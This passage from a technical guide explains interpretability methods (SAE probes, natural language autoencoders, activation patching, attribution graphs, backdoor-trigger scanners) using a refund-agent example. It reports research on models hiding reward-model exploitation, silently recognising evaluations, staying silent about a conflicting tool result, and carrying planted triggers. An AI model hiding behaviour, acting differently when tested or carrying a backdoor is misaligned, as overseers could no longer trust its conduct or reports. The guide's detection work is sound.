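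Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. But the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list detecting personal information among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. The shop should fit both kinds of probe and a small text classifier to its own data.

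### Why an agent chose a tool

Tatsat and Shater applied SAEs to AI agents, which work in steps and can call external tools such as a database search. Their probes use SAE features from just before each step to predict whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the next tool call will be. They averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens, converted the result into features at several layers, and trained the probes on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset.

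The table shows accuracy on held-out Nemotron examples. The last column is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which I calculated from the published counts for the SAE probes.

| Prediction | Model | Raw activations | SAE features | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 51.5% |
| Is a tool needed? | Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
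| Low, medium or high risk? | GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Low, medium or high risk? | Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 86.7% |

The columns use slightly different test examples, but raw activations did better in every comparison. The risk probe on SAE features barely beat always answering "low". With GPT-OSS, this probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. On a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, SAE features predicted the need for a tool better than raw activations with GPT-OSS (87.6% against 84.7%) but worse with Gemma (77.7% against 81.9%).

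The tool-need probe may be most useful for catching missed tool calls. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. In the held-out test, however, the probe predicted a need for a tool in 23% of the steps that didn't need one, so an agent that paused at every warning would often pause unnecessarily.

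Tatsat and Shater accept the loss of accuracy because an auditor can see which named features contributed to a warning. The names are not always helpful. Two of Gemma's top five features for tool need were labelled "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "high-freq common words, punctuation". Gemma's top five risk features were clearer, and all concerned passwords or logging in. But the study used keywords to define high-risk tools, and many of those tools handle accounts and passwords, so the probe may have learned to recognise that topic instead of the danger.

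Deleting the top ten features from the input to the GPT-OSS probe reversed 4 of 10 predictions. With Gemma, deleting 200 features reversed only 1 of 10. These deletions test what the probe relies on, but they don't show why the agent chose a tool, because the agent's own activations stayed the same.

Kiji Inspector, an open-source toolkit from the software company Dataiku, tries to explain the choice itself. Hapke and Cardozo (2026), in *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector*, describe six steps:

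1. A language model writes pairs of similar requests that need different tools. For example, one request asks for the latest version of a product, and the other asks the agent to change it.
2. The toolkit captures the activation at the token where the agent commits to a tool.
3. It trains an SAE on these activations without telling it which tool is correct.
4. It compares the pairs to find features associated with each choice.
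5. A language model labels those features and writes a report.
6. A further test checks whether each label predicts the particular tokens that activate the feature, which can expose a label that merely sounds plausible.

The toolkit has settings for five domains, including customer support, with 32 tools and 37 types of contrast. Hapke and Cardozo report that it revealed agents choosing the right tool for the wrong reason, but their announcement gives no figures for how often the toolkit's explanations are correct. The paired requests also differ in wording, so a feature that separates "What is the latest version?" from "Set the latest version" could represent the difference between a question and a command without influencing the choice of tool.

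Dataiku's experiments used four Nvidia B200 GPUs, although smaller experiments can run on less hardware. The project page, *Kiji Inspector*, describes the software as "under heavy active development", and some uses require changes to vLLM. The shop could try it on saved conversations but shouldn't make a live service depend on it yet.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in writing instead of as a set of numbered features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer reads one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from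 those paragraphs alone.

For a description *z* and a rebuilt activation AR(*z*), the verbalizer's basic reward is

$$r = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Suppose the verbalizer produces two descriptions of the same activation, "a customer wants a refund" and "an angry customer wants a refund on a clearance item". If the reconstructor gets closer to the original activation from the longer description, training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions like it. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions it receives.

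This reward does not require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text. The team therefore first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their case studies resembles a problem the shop might have. Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this explanation.

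NLAs also helped in a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its replies and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

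### Recognising a test without saying so

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model check whether the description referred to a test. They counted a response as showing recognition if at least one of its descriptions did.

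The share of responses counted this way exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude's visible text never mentioned being tested. Such mentions appeared in more than 5% of responses in only one evaluation, which tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail. In that evaluation, recognition showed up less often in the NLA explanations than in the visible text, partly because the randomly chosen tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage.

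The 5% line comes from 50 ordinary coding conversations, of which the method counted two. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. Counting a response if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also magnifies errors. If 0.1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the method would count about 4.9% of responses.

Comparisons between conditions are more convincing. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measured rate of test recognition or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Adding a test-associated direction to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The method seems to detect something real, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

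### Plausible but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

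They could check these claims because they had the original text. Nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking as directly, and the patterns that help spot false details about the text may not apply to it. If a description of the shop's failed conversation reads "the assistant believes clearance items are returnable", the engineer should look for the same idea at several tokens and in other failures, and check that it is absent from the matched normal cases.

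A description can score well on reconstruction and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that FVE compares activations and doesn't check the description's claims. A description that names the wrong Korean king could still help the reconstructor, because the name signals Korean history. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point with results from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations, so a description can identify an activation without describing its content well.

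A harder test is whether the descriptions reveal anything that the company couldn't learn by asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) runs this test on Qwen3-8B. One task is to identify which of nine native languages a writer speaks from an essay in English. The researchers ask the model directly, using 32 phrasings, to find out what it can report without an NLA. Before paying for an NLA, the shop could similarly ask its assistant why it promised the refund.

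### What NLAs cost to run

The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The shop may be able to avoid this by reusing an existing NLA. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announced free code and a way to try NLAs for several open models on Neuronpedia. A comment in the forum thread that instagraham posted lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, with little loss of FVE.

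NLAs are also slow because they write about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing all 300 tokens of a short refund conversation would produce 150,000 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs are therefore unsuitable for monitoring live traffic. In an investigation, the engineer can start with the explanations for a few dozen tokens around the wrong promise and read more only if a theme emerges.

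### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and answers an engineer's question about it, such as "Does the assistant think this item is returnable?" Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. Asking a question is more direct than reading an NLA's explanation, which might never mention returns, but the engineer needs to know what to ask.

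The question can also prompt a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction, and that the oracles produced confident but made-up explanations. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better ones may be more reliable. If the shop uses an oracle, the engineer should ask each question in several ways and try it on conversations that the assistant handled correctly. If the oracle answers "yes" for those too, its answer doesn't help explain the failure.

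## Tracing and testing the cause of one failure

Once an engineer suspects a cause, they can test it by changing it and checking whether the failure goes away. In the following example, which is invented along with all its numbers, the shop's assistant now works as an agent that can approve refunds by calling a tool. It runs on a 32-layer open-weight model that the shop has fine-tuned on old letters from its staff. The agent should refuse refunds on clearance items, and it nearly always does, except when the customer attaches a document containing the phrase "goodwill resolution".

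The investigation has eight steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on a copy of the live system.
2. Rule out faults in retrieval, the prompt and the tools.
3. Build pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected cause.
4. Locate the layers and tokens where that difference affects the decision.
5. Change the activations there, with controls.
6. Confirm the result on new cases.
7. Fix the cause.
8. Retest the whole agent.

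### Before looking inside the model

The engineer first replays the saved conversation 50 times on a copy of the live system, because the software picks each word partly at random and the result can vary between replays. The agent approves the refund in 36 of them.

Many failures have nothing to do with the model's internals, so the engineer reads the exact text that reached the model. The search step may have supplied last year's refund policy, or the hidden instructions may include an old example that contradicts the new one. The order database may have failed to mark the blender as a clearance item. The engineer can check for most of these faults by pasting in the correct policy and order record by hand. If the agent then refuses the refund, the fault is in ordinary software and the investigation can stop. In this case, the records are correct and the agent still approves the refund.

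Deleting parts of the document narrows the search further. If the document has 64 sentences and only one is responsible, six rounds of halving will find it.

The engineer then writes pairs of conversations that differ only in the suspected phrase. The document in one conversation offers a "goodwill resolution", and the document in the other offers a "written resolution". Both phrases should have the same number of tokens so that later tokens keep their positions. The choice of pair determines what the comparison can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where a model handles the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation shows where the model handles the language. The shop's pairs can't show how the agent reads the refund policy, because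 the policy is the same in both versions.

One pair is too few to rely on. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how models solve small logic problems, used 60 samples for most of its experiments. The shop's engineer prepares 60 pairs for the search and sets aside 100 other documents for later.

Counting approvals is a coarse measure, so the engineer uses the model's scores for the two decisions at the token where the agent chooses:

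$$m = z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{approve}}$$

This margin averages 3.0 in the normal runs, making refusal about 20 times as likely as approval, and −1.0 in the failing runs, making approval about 2.7 times as likely as refusal. The measurement is simplest when the agent decides immediately. If it reasons in writing first, the phrase may affect the decision through that reasoning, so the engineer has to find the first sentence where the normal and failing runs diverge.

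### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another. The engineer runs the normal conversation and saves its activations. Then the engineer runs the failing conversation but overwrites one activation with the saved copy, for example at layer 18 for the last prompt token. The later layers carry on from the altered activation and produce a new margin. If that margin is 2.2, the score is

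$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{failing}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{failing}}} = \frac{2.2 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.8$$

The patch has restored 80% of the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration, though scores can fall outside this range. The engineer should average the margins over all the pairs before dividing, because a single pair with nearly equal normal and failing margins can produce an enormous score.

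The patch's score also depends on whether it is calculated from margins or probabilities. If the only possible answers are "refuse" and "approve", margins of 3.0, −1.0 and 2.2 correspond to refusal probabilities of 95%, 27% and 90%. The same patch scores 0.92 on the probability scale. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of scale can change which locations look important. When GPT-2 XL recalled a fact about a subject, the subject's last token seemed to matter more on the probability scale than on the margin scale.

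Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces of the model, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and moving to smaller ones later. The invented scores for the refund case look like this:

| Residual stream after | Tokens of the phrase | Other tokens before the last | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input step | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 8 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
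| Layer 14 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Layer 18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Layer 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows would look the same for any failure of this kind. At the input, the two conversations differ only in the phrase, so restoring the phrase restores everything. After the final layer, only the last token's vector determines the next word. The middle rows are more useful because they show that most of the effect moves from the phrase to the last token between layers 8 and 18. Only attention can move information between tokens, so the engineer patches the attention heads in those layers one at a time and finds two, in layers 15 and 17, that account for most of the effect.

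Investigators can also patch in the opposite direction, from the failing conversation into the normal one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Patching failing activations into the normal conversation tests whether the activations they replace were necessary for the correct behaviour, whereas patching normal activations into the failing conversation tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

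Patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose the agent refuses only if it has registered both that the item is on clearance and that the policy excludes clearance items, and the phrase suppresses both signals. Restoring one signal in the failing run doesn't bring back the refusal, because the other is still missing, but removing either one from the normal run causes a wrong approval. If either signal alone were enough for a refusal, restoring one would bring back the refusal, while removing only one would have no effect. An engineer who patches in only one direction can therefore miss signals that contribute to the refusal.

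### Searching many locations at once

Patching every attention head at every token takes 614,400 runs for a single pair if the model has 32 layers with 32 heads each and the prompt has 600 tokens. At ten runs a second, that is about 17 hours.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each number affects the result. *Conversations* (2025), a study of steering, gives the formula, which multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the margin on the failing run:

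$$\text{estimated effect} = (h_{\text{normal}} - h_{\text{failing}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{failing}}$$

This assumes that the margin changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. That is reasonable for small changes but can fail badly when part of the model has saturated, meaning that a small change in its input has little effect.

Suppose the share of attention that a head gives to the phrase is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where *x* is 6 in the failing run and −2 in the normal run. The share falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but the approximation predicts a drop of only 0.02 because the curve is almost flat at *x* = 6, with a slope of 0.0025. The head that causes the failure would look irrelevant. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) complained in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that automated searches for a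 model's mechanisms relied on either slow algorithms or inaccurate approximations.

A sensible compromise is to shortlist locations with the approximation and then patch the top 100 properly. The engineer should also patch a random sample of locations with low estimates, and repeat the estimate using the slope from the normal run. Either check could reveal the saturated head.

### Removing and adding the suspected signal

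Patching replaces a whole activation, which holds much more than the agent's reaction to one phrase. A narrower test changes the activation along a single direction, *v*. To compute *v*, the engineer subtracts the average normal activation at layer 18 from the average failing one and scales the result to length 1.

Ablation removes a signal to see whether the behaviour stops. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for the model. Using an average value is somewhat better. For one direction, the engineer can reset only the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

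$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - c)\,v$$

Here *c* is the average of *v* · *h* in normal runs. Steering adds the signal instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the direction causes the wrong approvals, adding it to a conversation without the phrase should produce them too, and more of them as *α* grows. A steady increase across values of *α* is better evidence than an effect at one large value. Desai and colleagues built directions in much the same way for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found that the models' answers to multiple-choice questions shifted steadily. They also warn that too much steering can degrade a model's writing.

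*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports both tests on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a planted phrase. Some sparse autoencoder features identified prompts containing the phrase almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and adding some features caused it without the phrase.

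Any large enough change to a model will alter its answers, so the engineer needs controls. The table gives invented results for 100 conversations of each kind.

| Change at layer 18 | Wrong approvals with the phrase | Wrong approvals without it | Valid refunds approved | Delivery questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 4 | 96 | 94 |
| Reset the suspected direction | 13 | 4 | 95 | 94 |
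| Reset a random direction | 71 | 4 | 96 | 94 |
| Reset a direction for "express courier" | 66 | 4 | 96 | 93 |
| Add the suspected direction | 88 | 58 | 97 | 93 |
| Subtract a large multiple of it | 2 | 0 | 52 | 81 |

Resetting the suspected direction prevents most of the wrong approvals and leaves the other tasks almost unchanged. Adding it causes the failure in conversations without the phrase. These results are strong evidence that the direction contributes to the failure.

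The random direction is a weak control. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, it typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so resetting it changes almost nothing that the model uses. A direction built from another phrase, such as "express courier", is a stronger control because the model does use it. The engineer should also match the size of the changes, since moving the activation ten times as far is more likely to affect the output regardless of direction.

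The last row shows why the test should include the unrelated tasks. Subtracting a large multiple of the direction produces the fewest wrong approvals, but it also makes the agent refuse almost half of the valid refunds and make more mistakes about deliveries. The intervention has damaged the agent in general, so its effect on clearance items is weak evidence about the cause.

### Misleading interventions

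When an engineer removes a real cause, it can look unimportant because another part of the model takes over. Researchers have found backup attention heads that do little in ordinary runs but become active when the main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, deleting a head that normally adds 2.0 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.6.

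Removing several suspected heads together can expose the backups. The engineer can also use path patching, in which an altered activation reaches only one chosen component later in the model. In the refund case, this could show whether the head in layer 15 affects the decision directly or through the head in layer 17.

The opposite error is to mistake an irrelevant signal for a cause because the intervention creates a state that never occurs in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching only some directions of an activation can create this illusion. In a toy model, suppose the activation consists of two numbers. The first indicates whether the phrase is present, but later layers don't use it. They do use the second, but it is always 0 in normal use. The activation is therefore (1, 0) with the phrase and (0, 0) without it.

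If the engineer patches the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally, the patch removes the part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal and leaves (0.5, −0.5). Moving the second number from 0 to −0.5 activates a pathway that played no part in the failure, and this changes the output. The engineer may then wrongly conclude that the model was using its record of the phrase.

Copying a complete activation from a real run is less likely to cause this problem, because the model computed that activation, though for a different input. An engineer who changes a single direction can compare the altered activations with a few thousand real ones. If the altered activations lie much further from their nearest neighbours than real activations do, a smaller change would be more informative.

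### From the cause to a fix

The engineer chose the layer, direction and strength using the same 60 pairs, so these choices may fit quirks of those pairs. To check, the engineer writes down a prediction and tests it on the 100 documents set aside earlier, which should include different products, customers and kinds of document. Resetting the direction lowers wrong approvals from 70 to 15, close to the earlier result.

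A broader test checks whether the proposed mechanism is complete. *A Implies B* held every attention head outside the proposed mechanism at its value for the original prompt and let only the heads in the mechanism respond to an altered prompt. The model's answers changed nearly as much as when every head could respond. If the shop's two heads produced only a third of the full effect in such a test, the engineer would know to look for more heads.

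The shop also needs to find out how many of its failures this cause explains. Of 40 wrong approvals in its logs, 26 involved the phrase, and resetting the direction corrects 22 of those. The 14 that did not involve the phrase need another explanation.

None of this shows why the model learned the association, but the engineer now knows where to look. The engineer searches the fine-tuning data and finds 300 staff letters containing "goodwill resolution", all approving a refund. The shop can add letters in which staff use the phrase while refusing a refund, then fine-tune the model again. It should also make the refund tool reject clearance items automatically, which would have prevented the losses even if nobody knew the cause. The shop could steer the live model as a stopgap, but customers would then be exposed to every side effect in the table.

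After the fix, the engineer reruns the original pairs. If the retrained agent's average margin is 3.1 without the phrase and 2.9 with it, the phrase has lost nearly all its influence. The engineer also repeats the behavioural tests and adds synonyms such as "gesture of goodwill", in case the agent has only learned to ignore the exact words.

### Attribution graphs

Patching needs a matched pair of prompts, and it identifies locations in the model but not what they represent. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and traces which concepts contributed to the next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

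The method first replaces the model's MLPs with something easier to read. A network called a cross-layer transcoder turns the residual stream at each layer into a short list of active features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The features then predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. If *a*<sup>k</sup> is the list of features at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer *l* is

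$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k\to l}\,a^{k}$$

The replacement model is the original model with these predictions in place of its MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was correct and less than 80% confident.

Half is too low to explain one failure faithfully, so the method uses a corrected copy for the prompt under study. This copy adds back the transcoder's errors and holds the attention weights at their values from the original run. It then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

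In the graph, each active feature is a node, and so are the input tokens, the transcoder's errors and the possible next words. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activity of *s* times the weight between them:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "goodwill" feature has an activity of 2.0 and connects to an "approve the request" feature with a weight of 0.6. The edge between them is the product, 1.2. If a "clearance item" feature contributes −0.5 and everything else adds 0.1, the total input to the approval feature is 0.8. The engineer can see how much each earlier feature contributed.

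Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand and follow the main paths.

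One example is a prompt that introduces the fictional National Digital Analytics Group and starts its acronym with "N". The model completes it with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths to this answer. Each starts at one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and passes through features for writing that word's first letter.

A path in the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by strengthening or weakening a feature in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results generally matched the graphs, with some deviations.

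In 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and noted that their published examples were successes. A company investigating one important failure therefore probably won't get satisfying insight from the method. The estimate is rough and comes from the method's inventors, so a newcomer may do worse.

The rate is low partly because the original graphs don't explain attention. They show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. If "goodwill resolution" works by drawing attention away from the refund policy, the engineer would see a weak policy signal but not what weakened it. In 2026, Neuronpedia released a tool from the OpenMOSS project that adds attention to the graphs, but the one-quarter estimate predates it.

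### Choosing the software

An engineer can make attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open library that Anthropic credits to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two researchers in its fellowship programme. It builds the graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user change features to test a path. According to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library's package page, transcoders are available for these models:

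| Model | Sizes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B |
| Gemma 2 | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B |
| GPT-OSS | 20B |

Gemma 2 2B runs on a free cloud GPU with 15 GB of memory, and Neuronpedia offers circuit-tracer in the browser. A company that has fine-tuned its model will need to check that the transcoders still fit the fine-tuned model. It should also check the source of circuit-tracer's PyPI package before installing it, because the package comes from a copy of the project under the account Caerii, while the citation on the PyPI page links to a repository run by decoderesearch.

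TransformerLens and NNsight are the usual tools for patching, ablation and steering. TransformerLens reimplements each supported model and gives corresponding parts the same names across models, so code written for one model often works on another. NNsight wraps the original model and supports most models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models.

Whether TransformerLens or NNsight is faster depends on the job. Circuit-tracer uses TransformerLens by default, and its PyPI page describes the NNsight backend as slower, less memory-efficient and still experimental. Gemma 3 works only with NNsight. In the serving test by Blum and colleagues, NNsight was faster than TransformerLens.

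The shop could start with TransformerLens if it supports the model, and use NNsight if it doesn't. With either tool, the engineer should first check that the unaltered copy of the model gives nearly the same margins as the live one. If it doesn't, the engineer may end up explaining a fault in the copy.

### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

A narrow question makes it easier to measure whether an investigation method works. For example, Microsoft researchers built a scanner that checks whether an open-weight model has a planted trigger phrase. It looks for phrases the model memorised in training and tests whether adding them to a prompt changes the model's behaviour.

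In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner on 47 models with known triggers and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 |

For the fixed sentence, the scanner's detection rate ranged from four of six models in one small family to all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini. On 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods. It often worked without the exact trigger, because parts of the phrase also set off the behaviour in many models.

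The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the rule given earlier for setting thresholds, this is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%. The insecure-code result is based on only six models from two families. In the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the suggested phrases barely changed the output, so the scores did not indicate that the scanner had come close to flagging these models.

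The scanner also needs a way to recognise suspicious behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for security flaws in code. The shop would probably have to write its own measure to find a trigger for improper refunds. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also requires the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of trigger. Microsoft recommends it as one safeguard among several.

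Triggers based on meaning are a harder problem than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the behaviour. The test used simple sampling instead of Microsoft's full procedure, which may extract more.

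Other methods have limits too. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on about 800 models with planted triggers, and none reliably exposed every trigger. The most successful method ranked a list of candidate tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the planted behaviour worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger in the list. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary of 128,000, but if the trigger were two tokens long, there would be about 16 billion pairs to test.

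Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to the shop's, in which the investigator knows the bad action and must find what kind of situation causes it. Searching the model's activations with their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic settings. For the refund agent, deleting sentences from the failed conversation is still the quicker way to find the phrase.

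## Products, staff and the cost of an investigation

The shop's engineer could run the refund investigation with free software, so most of the cost would be the engineer's time. Some vendors sell products that they say will shorten that work. The main product is Silico, from Goodfire, which built Rakuten's detectors.

### Silico

Silico is a workspace in which AI agents plan and run experiments on a customer's model. For example, a user might ask why a model approves certain refunds. The agents propose explanations, write the code, run it on GPUs and report the results, and the user can check each step. Goodfire claims on its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, that Silico works on all types of AI model. In May 2026, the page offered access on request and listed neither a price nor the supported models. Customers connect their own model and data, so a company that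 uses a closed model through an API can't inspect that model with Silico.

In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gave an example of a fault that such research can find. Several language models agreed that a person should drive home after four drinks because everyone else had drunk eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to one neuron that tracked the number of drinks but responded too weakly, and strengthening that neuron corrected the answer.

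A subscription costs $1,000 a month, which is the price per seat for enterprise customers, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Balsam estimates that this covers 5 to 10 autonomous experiments a week, depending on their size, or roughly $23 to $46 each. Customers can also spend their subscription credits on GPU time, or connect their own GPUs at no extra charge. Projects staffed by Goodfire's researchers can cost seven figures.

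The shop's data may go to companies other than Goodfire. Silico's agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so any conversation an agent reads could pass through one of those companies. According to the research firm Verdantix, individuals download Silico as a macOS program, and enterprises can install a version on their own infrastructure. Installing it there keeps the model's weights in-house, but the shop should still ask what text the agents send out.

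Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* (June 2026), Goodfire may use a customer's uploaded weights and datasets only to provide the service. For "workflow data", which includes prompts, agent actions and reports, it receives a permanent licence that covers training its own systems, but it may not identify the customer or reveal confidential information in doing so. If an engineer pastes a failed refund conversation into a prompt, that conversation becomes workflow data. The shop should remove personal details first, or negotiate an exclusion in the order form, which overrides the general terms.

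Goodfire reports that an outside auditor found no exceptions in its SOC 2 Type II audit, which tests whether a company follows its security procedures over a period of time. The audit does not assess whether Silico's explanations are correct.

Most of the evidence for Silico's explanations comes from Goodfire. Balsam reports that a one-day internal hackathon produced leading detectors for dangerous uses of protein models, and that his team has several times removed half of a model's parameters without hurting its performance. Outside users have also shared projects, including one on whether models notice concepts that researchers have injected into their activations. People are evidently doing real research with Silico, but none of this measures how often it finds the true cause of a failure.

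The shop could measure that itself during a trial. It would fine-tune a small model to approve refunds whenever an odd phrase appears, ask Silico to explain the approvals, and repeat this with a few other planted faults. It should also test one model with no planted fault to see whether the agents invent an explanation.

A buyer still has to supply matched examples of failure and success, decide what counts as a failure, and test the proposed cause on new cases. Balsam warns that an agent can do brilliant work and still miss a detail that invalidates the result. Goodfire also restricts some uses of Silico. A security firm, for example, would need to talk to Goodfire before using it for cyber-related research.

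### What happened to Ember

Goodfire's earlier product, Ember, required much less of its customers, who didn't need GPUs or the models' weights. Goodfire hosted Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and customers used an API to search for features inside them and make those features stronger or weaker. Ember launched in December 2024, according to Contrary Research, which is run by an investment firm.

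Users found that weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Balsam now attributes this to the shape of the model's concepts. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, so it puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

By July 2026, Goodfire was consolidating this work into Silico, according to API Evangelist's API catalogue entry, *Goodfire*. That makes Ember a poor choice for new projects and puts existing code at risk. The small library described in Socket's *ember-inspect*, which runs standard tests on Ember's models, requires a Goodfire API key and will stop working if the service closes. Former customers can use Goodfire's published dictionaries for the two Llama models to rebuild the feature search and steering on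 their own machines, though they need an engineer to do it.

### The tools compared

The shop might also pay for labelling software. Ellf, for example, has a free plan for one developer and charges $190 to $250 per developer per month for its team plans. The most expensive plan allows unlimited annotators, but the shop has to find and pay them.

| Tool | Job | Access needed | Price or licence | Skills needed | Main limit |
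|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silico | Agents that run experiments on a model | Model weights | $1,000 per seat per month | Judging experiments | Accuracy of its explanations unknown |
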